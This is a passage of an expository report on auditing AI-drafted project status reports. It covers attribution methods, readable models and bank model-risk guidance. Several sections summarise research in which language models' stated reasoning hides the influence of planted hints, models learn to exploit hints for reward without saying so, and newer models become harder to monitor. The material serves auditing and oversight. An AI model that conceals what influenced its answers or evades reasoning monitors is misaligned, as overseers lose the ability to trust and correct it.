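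Even when a forecast depends on a single input, that input can get a positive score where increasing it would lower the forecast. Suppose the forecast risk is 10% for a typical project, which has spent 30% of its budget. The risk peaks at 30% when 55% of the budget is spent, then falls to 25% at 62%. For a project at 62%, spending gets a score of plus 15 points, the difference between 25% and the typical project's 10%. But the forecast is already falling at that point, so more spending would lower it.

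The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to behave one way near the project and another way far from it, as most neural networks are. It doesn't cover linear models, which attribution methods describe correctly. It is also a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five sets of tabular data and three of images, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases, and nothing showed in advance which.

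These results contradict some of the advice institutions get. CFA Institute says that SHAP and LIME together let risk managers find out whether a credit model uses postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. But Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP close to guessing on tasks that include deciding whether a model depends on an input it should ignore. They also quote clinical-trial researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, although such values don't establish that.

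Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of the size they specify more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. An auditor can run a small forecasting model that many times quickly. If all ten inputs were yes-or-no questions, the auditor could try all 1,024 combinations and wouldn't need attribution scores.

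The language model that writes the drafts takes thousands of tokens of records as input. An attribution method might give high scores to "3.1 million" and "5.0 million" when the model writes "62%". These scores would suggest which ledger row to check, but the auditor could learn more by changing that row and generating the draft again. Adebayo and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate such explanations.

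### Stated reasoning

A language model's stated reasoning is much easier to read than a chart of scores. For the bridge report, the model might write that spending is 3.1 million out of 5.0 million, that this is 62%, that the schedule has slipped by three weeks, and that the project is therefore "at risk". An auditor can check each step against the records, whether or not the model used these steps to reach the label.

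She may also want to use the text as evidence of why the model chose "at risk". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used stated reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model. Barez and colleagues call such reasoning faithful only if it is sound, the answer depends on it, and it includes all the relevant causes. They suggest testing the second condition by replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

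They also describe models that make an error in one step and later use the right value without mentioning the correction. In their example, the reasoning gives a triangle's longest side as 16, but then uses the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides. The final answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps wouldn't reach it.

#### Tests with planted hints

Turpin and colleagues developed the most common test of faithfulness in 2023. They put worked multiple-choice examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the stated reasoning never mentioned the pattern. The models justified their wrong answers with detailed arguments about the subject.

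These were old models. Newer "reasoning models" are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three of them with ordinary models. They asked a question normally, then added a sentence such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer switched to D, they had a second model judge whether the reasoning described the professor's influence and didn't just repeat the sentence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the influence in 59% of the switched cases, against 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

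The result depended a lot on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 25% when a black square marked the suggested answer, and every model's rate was near 0% when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Chua and Evans also asked GPT-4o to score answers as a training system might, and it gave higher scores to answers that hid the hint. They suggest that training on such scores could partly explain why ordinary models do worse.

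Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern, and an answer that the model supposedly had unauthorised access to. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning should not be taken as more honest. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

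Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the six-hint design on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an influential hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size. With a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A provider that shows customers only the final answer may therefore withhold the more revealing text.

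Young's numbers also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints based on a user's opinion, the methods agreed little more than they would by chance. So the agency shouldn't treat any of these percentages as a property of the model it rents.

The auditor could run the test itself with a hint that matters to its work, such as an officer's remark that a project "feels on track". Suppose it adds the remark to 100 bundles of records that produced "at risk". The status changes to "on track" in 24 of them, and the reasoning mentions the remark in 9 of those 24. When the auditor reruns the bundles without the remark, 4 of the 100 change anyway, so the remark accounts for about 20 of the 24 changes. If none of the chance changes was among the 9, the reasoning mentions the remark in 9 of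 the roughly 20 cases where it had an effect, or 45%. Otherwise the rate is lower. The reasoning has therefore left out the officer's influence in at least half of the cases where it mattered.

#### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests are too harsh because they count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model does many computations at once, and any short text about them has to leave things out. In their experiments with Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, other measures of faithfulness accepted many of the cases that the hint test rejected, more than half in some models. When the models could write more, they mentioned the hints much more often.

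This is a fair criticism of calling every omission a false account. Barez and colleagues don't ask for a complete record of the computation either. But the agency's auditor wants to know whether something improper influenced the status. If the officer's remark decided it, reasoning that mentions only the budget and the schedule omits the fact she needs, even if everything in it is true.

The hint tests are also artificial. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) notes this criticism, but its own tests on questions about images also found that models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned biases far more often than other models did. Most of the hint tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model may need little written reasoning to answer.

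METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) concludes from experiments that a model's stated reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice. METR recommends treating this reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory, not as a narrative of how the model thinks. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there.

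Choosing one of four labels for a one-page report is probably not that hard, so the agency should expect stated reasoning to be more useful for complex calculations than for status labels. An auditor can act on what the reasoning includes, for example a line about following the officer's opinion, but the absence of such a line doesn't show that the opinion had no effect.

#### The state of monitoring in 2026

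Developers call stated reasoning "monitorable" if someone who reads it can tell what the model did and what influenced it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a leading model from September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra does a task and a second model reads its reasoning and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint affected Astra's answer. Under ordinary conditions, most of the decline in the second model's performance came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The decline mostly disappeared when the reasoning was longer.

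When testers added a patient's opinion to one set of health questions, it shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning, even when long, still gave what looked like an independent rationale. An officer's remark in a project file could have the same effect. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only final answers did better on Astra. An auditor should therefore read both the reasoning and the final answers.

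Changes in model design could reduce monitorability further. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers objected to Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation without written text. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read the models' reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

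A new model version can make the agency's old checks of stated reasoning worthless without making the reports any worse. The agency should repeat the hint test whenever the provider changes the model, and it shouldn't use stated reasoning as the only control for anything important.

### Methods that look inside the model

Another way to avoid relying on a model's own account is to examine its activations. The simplest tool is a probe, the small detector that Goyal and colleagues trained to recognise lies. Even if a probe detects information in the activations that the project is over budget, this doesn't show that the model used that information to choose the status.

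A sparse autoencoder tries to find such pieces of information without someone naming them first. At any point in the computation, a model's activations are a long list of numbers, and most of these numbers take part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers train a separate network to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. The training minimises:

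$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the version rebuilt from the dictionary, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. People then name a feature, for example "costs above plan", after reading the texts that activate it. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong. The rebuilt activations also never match the originals perfectly.

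An attribution graph links features to show which ones contributed to a particular output. Barez and colleagues describe an example by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" with features that calculate the sum more exactly. It got the sum right, but when someone asked how, it incorrectly described the school method of carrying the one.

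An auditor could use a graph like this to test whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a prompt that contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an internal analysis showed that the steps had little effect on the answer and that the hint had produced it. Researchers confirm such a finding by altering the suspected feature inside the model and checking whether the output changes, because a graph, like the written derivation, can be plausible without showing how the model reached its answer.

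These methods remain unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only part of the computation. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors of harmful requests that used features from sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

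No published audit appears to have used these methods to verify an institutional report. Researchers have mostly tried them on short questions, sums and safety tests. The auditor needs only the ledger and a calculator to check the "62%", so the agency has little reason to pay for this work. It would be more useful to a developer trying to find out why a model keeps making the same mistake.

### Explaining the process instead of the model

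Debevoise supports its view that institutions usually don't need to explain the model by separating five kinds of explanation. Applied to the agency, they would be:

- **Process:** who did what, including which records went in, what the model drafted, and what the officer changed.
- **Design:** which model the agency uses, what it is for, and how it works in general.
- **Data:** what information trained the model and what information it received for this report.
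- **Rationale:** the main factors behind the status.
- **Model:** the mechanism inside the model that turned the records into this text.

Debevoise argues that a law firm's hiring committee, like the loan officer, can describe its procedure and give its main reasons, and that people shouldn't demand more of a machine.

The argument works well for process, which the agency can explain from its own records and logs. Process is also closer to what the users of an audit ask for. CFA Institute says the things regulators and compliance officers need include traceable documentation, accountability logs and fairness measures, while internal auditors' needs include comparison with established human methods. It also warns that there is no universal standard for judging the quality of AI explanations and that people tend to trust these explanations too readily.

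The rationale for a decision is harder to establish. Debevoise imagines a tool that scores job applications and can name the two factors that weighed most in its decision. The example assumes that the tool can identify those factors correctly, which the tests of attribution and stated reasoning put in doubt. A hiring committee may also give false reasons, but its members can answer questions and take responsibility for the decision. With a language model, dependable reasons have to come from something other than the model's own explanation, such as a written rule that decides the status.

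Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, credit and access to public benefits. Systems that run critical infrastructure are also listed, but the right doesn't cover them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can limit the right, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

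The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Debevoise calls these process and rationale. The article doesn't require an account of the model's weights or activations. But an organisation that let a model choose the outcome would still have to state the main elements of the decision, and it couldn't safely copy them from the model's stated reasoning.

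The agency's project reports probably fall outside Article 86, because they describe construction projects and not people. If the agency used the same drafting system to help decide who receives a housing benefit, the article could apply. Either way, a director who withdraws money from an "off track" project will have to give the people running it reasons she can defend.

### Matching explanations to audit questions

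An auditor can use any of these explanations to decide where to look. She shouldn't pass a report because of one until she has confirmed it by a check that doesn't depend on the explanation. The checks differ by question:

| Audit question | What can help | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | No explanation of the model | Look for evidence outside the model, such as invoices or a site visit |
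| Do the records support the claim? | Stated reasoning, which may show the records and sums the claim depends on | Open the records and redo the sums |
| How did the report come about? | An explanation of the process | Compare it with the logs and saved drafts |
| Which inputs affect the delay forecast? | Feature attribution, as a first guess | Change those inputs and run the forecast again |
| Did something improper influence the status? | Stated reasoning, if it mentions the influence | Remove the influence from a copy of the records and rerun it several times |
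| How did the model compute the text? | Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, for those with the weights | Alter the suspected feature and see whether the text changes |

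## Choosing between an opaque model and a partly transparent one

Neither attribution scores nor stated reasoning reliably explains why the language model chose a status label, so the agency might do better to choose the label with a method the auditor can read. Every candidate method still has a part the auditor can't read, and the auditor needs to know where that part begins.

### How the candidates work

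A scorecard adds up points. The agency's scorecard might give a project 2 points for a missing permit, 1 for a late first inspection and 2 for spending that runs well ahead of the building work, and label any project with 3 or more points "at risk". The bridge project, with no permit and a late inspection, gets 3. A director can check that total by hand, but she can't see from the card why a missing permit is worth 2 points. That number may come from a statistical fit to old projects or from a discussion in a meeting.

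A rule list is a series of if-then rules that software applies in order, stopping at the first one that fits. The agency's list might give "insufficient evidence" if there is no inspection note; otherwise "off track" if the forecast completion date is more than six months late; otherwise "at risk" if the risk of further delay is above 30%; and otherwise "on track". Because the order matters, a project with no inspection note that is nine months late gets "insufficient evidence", though someone who reads only the rule about lateness will expect "off track". A list of 200 rules would be readable line by line, but hardly anyone could predict what it would do. As with the scorecard, the list doesn't show why someone chose 30%.

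A generalized additive model, or GAM, learns a separate curve or table of scores for each input and adds the scores up. For a yes-or-no outcome such as delay, the formula is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the risk, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f_j$ turns one input into a score. Some versions, known as GA²Ms, also allow scores for pairs of inputs. The delay forecast from the attribution example, which gave the bridge a 36% risk, fits this form:

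| Term | The bridge project | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.20 |
| Permit | Missing | +0.81 |
| First inspection | Six weeks late | +0.54 |
| Permit and inspection as a pair | Both problems | +0.27 |
| Total | | −0.58 |

The total converts to a risk of $1/(1+e^{0.58})$, or 36%, compared with 10% from the starting value alone. A plain GAM without the pair term would put the bridge's risk at 30%, so leaving out combinations can make predictions less accurate. If the agency gets the permit, the scores of 0.81 and 0.27 disappear, the total falls to −1.66 and the risk falls to 16%. The director can read this actual 20-point drop from the model, whereas SHAP attributed 15 points to the permit.

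The scores are easy to misread as percentage points. The permit's +0.81 raises the risk from 10% to 20% for a project with no other problems, but from 50% to 69% for one already in trouble. Correlated inputs are a problem here too, because retraining on slightly different projects could move much of the score from the permit to the inspection while the forecasts stay nearly the same. A person can follow the calculation exactly and still not know whether the permit causes the delay.

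Scorecards, rule lists and GAMs need inputs that already have a clear meaning, such as dates and amounts, so they can't use site photographs directly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict concepts a person has named, then use only those concepts to predict the answer. The agency might use one network to score each photograph for "foundations complete" and "standing water on site", and a small readable model to estimate progress from those scores. An officer who can see that the foundations aren't complete can correct that score and so change the estimate, although the way the network gets from pixels to concepts remains opaque.

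The agency could estimate the completion date with a hybrid model, which adds a learned correction to the result of an equation. If 40% of the building work remains and the contractor completes 5% a month, the equation gives eight more months. The learned correction might add 1.5 months because similar projects slowed down in winter. The auditor can check the eight months but not the 1.5, so the system should store the two numbers separately. She should also check how large the correction usually is. If it often adds six months to an eight-month estimate, much of the final estimate comes from the part she can't check. Training both parts together makes this worse, because the correction can take over effects that the equation should describe.

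The agency can also keep its language model but use it only for wording. A forecast and a rule list determine the status label, software prints the label in its box, and the model writes the paragraph around it. The rules that produced the label are then the reasons for it. The model's choice of words and emphasis remains opaque, and it could still write "progress is broadly satisfactory" under an "off track" label. The audit unit would have to check the prose, but it could stop asking the model why it chose the status.

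### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive formula. AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor.

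*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning program that was trained on the same data and learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that lowered these patients' risk.

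The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA²M on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model's asthma term had a negative score, and a doctor could see the term and remove it. A history of heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably for a similar reason. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The GA²M's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

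More testing on old records wouldn't have exposed the asthma rule, because the patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. The rule made the model more accurate on those records, so removing it could lower the test score while making the model safer to use. The agency could have the same problem if it always sends an extra engineer to projects with a contractor dispute and those projects then finish on time. A forecasting model trained on those projects would predict less delay when there is a dispute. An auditor who knows about the engineers could find this error by reading one line of a GAM, but one who doesn't might conclude that disputes really do reduce delay.

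### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for models like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her conclusion covers high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, and has five main premises:

1. Readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, at least on structured data with meaningful inputs.
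2. A post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model completely. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map can show where in an image a network found its evidence, but not what it did with it.
4. People find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts the model didn't have. A judge who knows something unusual about a case can't tell whether the score already reflects it.
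5. Opaque models with many inputs invite mistakes that nobody notices. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It can draw on more than 130 answers, and a typing error in one of them can affect a defendant's liberty.

Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let organisations use black boxes but require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

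Her evidence for the first premise includes a rule list for predicting rearrest in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. She also argues more generally that if many different models fit a data set almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. But nobody knows beforehand how varied the good models are for a new task, and Rudin acknowledges that searching for the best short rule list can take a lot of computing and expert time.

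Most of the argument depends on that first premise. If a readable model is just as accurate, even a small advantage in checking it is enough reason to choose it. If it is clearly less accurate, the other premises still describe real disadvantages of opacity, but someone has to weigh them against the extra errors. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because explanations that are wrong in 10% of cases can still be right in the case at hand, although the auditor usually can't tell whether they are.

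#### Text and images

Short rule lists don't work on raw photographs or free text, because a single pixel or word means little on its own. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, so a person can see which examples the network used. But the network measures similarity in its own internal representation, so a person who sees two matching wings still doesn't know what made the network match them. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that changes people barely notice, such as image compression, could alter which examples such a network matched.

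No model whose computation a person can follow writes a page of varied, fluent prose, so the agency's only readable option for drafting the report is a fixed template. Rudin's argument can therefore apply to the agency's choice of status but not to its choice of drafting tool.

#### Misreading a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a model with two inputs and its full formula, while others saw more inputs or no formula. People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output but no better at deciding when to follow it. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suggest that the extra detail distracted them.

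Kaur, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that experts also have trouble. Many of the data scientists they studied trusted GAMs and SHAP charts too much, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed. This weakens the claim that readable models make decisions safer by themselves. People with medical knowledge found Caruana's asthma rule by examining the model before anyone used it, which is a different job from glancing at a formula while making one decision after another. The agency should have its auditors and engineers do that examination, and shouldn't assume that a director will repeat it for every report.

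#### Concepts that leak

A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a decimal for each concept rather than a yes or no. If its two parts are trained together, the first part can use the decimals to carry other information. For example, "foundations complete" might be 0.93 for photographs with one contractor's logo and 0.91 for photographs with another's. The second part could learn to use that difference, even though an officer would read both numbers as "yes".

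*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark, Lage and colleagues, 2021) showed that such models could do better than chance on a task for which their named concepts carried no useful information. The useful information must have been in the decimals passed between the model's two parts. The agency could prevent much of this by training the two parts separately and passing on only "yes" or "no", but the model may then be less accurate. In Koh and colleagues' test on 200 bird species, an ordinary network got the species wrong about 17% of the time, a concept model trained as a whole about 20%, and one with separately trained parts about 24%.

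### How much accuracy transparency costs

People often state the trade-off as a law: the more readable the model, the less accurate it must be. One version of this is true by definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models someone is willing to consider, $\mathcal{G}$ the readable ones among them, and $R$ a model's error rate on all future cases. Then:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} R(g)$$

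Readable models aren't always less accurate than opaque ones. The best possible model is at least as accurate as the best readable one, but the two can be equally accurate, and any real model is trained on limited data. A flexible method can learn chance patterns in that data and do worse than a simple one, which may be why random forests were less accurate than the GA²M on pneumonia. The agency still can't infer from this whether a readable model would be less accurate on its own task.

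For tabular data, the evidence mostly favours readable models or shows that they lose little accuracy. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer, Weinzierl and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model (GAM) with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets. They tuned each method extensively, with 68,500 training runs in total, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

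Opaque models for tables are also improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, the tuned version averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, averaged 0.822, on a scale where the best method on each data set scores 1 and the worst scores 0. This scale can make small differences look large. If every method on a data set had an AUC between 0.850 and 0.858, the worst would still score 0 and the best 1. The agency therefore can't convert such a result into a number of wrong forecasts.

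The loss of accuracy can also be small when sorting text into categories. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes models that score a text on named concepts before classifying it. On four standard data sets, their accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. Useful concepts are easy to name for these tasks, which included telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Deciding whether an inspector's note implies a serious structural problem may be harder.

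Koh and colleagues' older results on images show how much the loss of accuracy from using a concept model depends on the task. Concept models made more errors than an ordinary network on bird images, but did slightly better at grading the severity of arthritis on knee X-rays, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44. The knee concepts were the signs radiologists already use for grading, which may explain the difference.

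The agency can measure the loss on its own projects. Suppose it trains a GAM and an opaque model on older projects, then asks both whether each of 1,000 more recent projects would finish late. The opaque model is right and the GAM wrong on 45 projects, and the GAM is right and the opaque model wrong on 30. They are both right or both wrong on the rest. The GAM's accuracy is therefore 1.5 percentage points lower. With $b = 45$, $c = 30$ and $n = 1{,}000$, an approximate 95% interval for the loss is:

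$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range from −0.2 to 3.2 points. The GAM may be no worse, or it may make up to about 190 more wrong forecasts a year across 6,000 reports. If 190 would be unacceptable, the agency needs a larger test before it decides.

### What US bank regulators count as a model

Banks have had to manage these choices for longer than most institutions, and their regulators' rules influence how other organisations divide up the work. On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

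The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rule-based processes with no such theories behind their design or use. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old definition didn't require complexity and also covered methods based on "mathematical" theories.

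The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the 2011 version applied mainly to banks with $1 billion or more.

The guidance doesn't cover the invented agency, which isn't a bank. But suppose a bank built the same pipeline, with a statistical forecast of delay, a list of threshold rules and a language model that writes the page:

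| Part of the pipeline | What it does | Is it a "model" under SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast | Turns project records into a 36% risk of delay | Yes, if it is complex enough |
| Threshold rules | Turn 36% into "at risk" | Probably not |
| Language model | Writes the paragraph | Outside the guidance |

Only the forecast is clearly a model, and a simple enough forecast might not be. For example, a statistician could fit a scorecard to thousands of old projects, but applying it would take only addition. The threshold rules might be models too. A 30% threshold chosen because it is a round number has no theory behind it, but if the bank calculated it from the costs of missed delays and needless interventions, the rule is based on economic reasoning and the exclusion may not apply.

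The definition leaves two of the three parts without model risk guidance, although an error in either could ruin the report. Suppose the forecast gives the risk as 0.36 and the rule compares it with 30, because one programmer used fractions and another used percentages. The rule would never label a project "at risk", and a thorough review of the forecast alone would not reveal the error. The regulators do ask banks to set suitable controls for tools outside the guidance, and they warn that a sound model can be risky if someone misuses it. An institution that uses this definition in its own policy should add a test of the whole pipeline, from the records to the finished report.

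The guidance is more useful on how to review the forecast. It says reviewers should examine the forecast's design, compare its results with what happened and keep monitoring it. Where theory is hard to assess, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. Comparison with a readable model would come close to Rudin's weaker proposal. Banks should still learn how an outside supplier's product is designed and test how well it performs, even if the supplier withholds the code.

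#### Generative AI after April

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by 4 December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a separate request by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for comments on its technology examinations.

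The American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI themselves. But in June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending.

The OCC then filled part of the gap by itself. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence.) The framework also creates no requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

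The framework bases the level of control on the consequences of failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By that standard, the agency's threshold rules deserve at least as much attention as its language model, because directors move money based on the label. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), explainability is also a factor in the framework's sample risk scores. There, it means that someone can trace an output to reasons good enough for the bank's legal duties, such as telling a customer why it refused credit.

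Mayer Brown also highlights a suggestion that a bank could state a system's limits in testable terms and treat anything outside them as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. This suits a language model confined to wording. If the agency's model may describe the status but not change it, a draft that changes "at risk" to "off track" has failed, even if "off track" later proves correct.

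The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with AI assistance, and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Many institutions disclose less, but the footnote doesn't specify which parts the AI drafted or what the human checked.

### A procedure for choosing

The agency should choose separately for each part of the pipeline, starting with what a mistake there would cost. Suppose a needless intervention in a healthy project costs 9,000 and a missed delay costs 21,000. If $p$ is the risk of delay, intervening is worthwhile when $21{,}000\,p$ is greater than $9{,}000\,(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 30%. A director can then examine and dispute the reason for the threshold.

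These costs can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. In the test on 1,000 projects, suppose all 45 of the GAM's extra errors were needless interventions and all 30 of the opaque model's were missed delays. Those errors would cost 405,000 for the GAM and 630,000 for the opaque model, so the GAM would be cheaper despite being less accurate.

The choice depends partly on the type of data. The ledger and the schedule already contain meaningful numbers, so the agency should start with a scorecard or a GAM and ask anyone who prefers an opaque model to show what it adds. Photographs and inspectors' notes need an opaque step, but the agency can limit the loss of transparency by having that step produce a few yes-or-no findings that an officer can check against the photograph or note. Where a reliable equation exists, such as remaining work divided by pace, the agency should use it and keep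 the learned correction separate.

Next, the agency should test the candidates with the people who have to understand them. A director needs to know why a project is "at risk" and what would change that. An auditor must be able to recompute the label, and an engineer should be able to spot a relationship that makes no sense, like the asthma rule. The agency could give each of them a few old projects, including one where the model is badly wrong, and ask them to predict the model's output if the permit arrived. If they can predict the output but don't notice the bad case, as happened with the apartment prices, the model is readable, but its readability hasn't made them good at catching its mistakes.

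The agency should only then decide how much accuracy to give up, and it should set that limit before it sees the final test results. Given the invented numbers, a sensible design would use a GAM for the delay forecast, a short rule list for the status, and the language model for the wording.

If the opaque forecast proves much better, the agency can use it without letting it set the label, by running both forecasts and sending a report to an officer whenever the two disagree. The forecasts disagreed on 75 of the 1,000 test projects. At that rate, officers would get about 450 reports a year.

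## Defining status categories that can be checked

If each status label in a closed list has a written test, an auditor can show that a label is wrong by applying its test to the project's records. She can't do this when a language model describes the project in its own words as "broadly on course, with some slippage possible", because that description fits almost any project. Using a closed list also lets her count the labels across 6,000 reports, compare one quarter with the next, and quickly see whether repeated runs agree.

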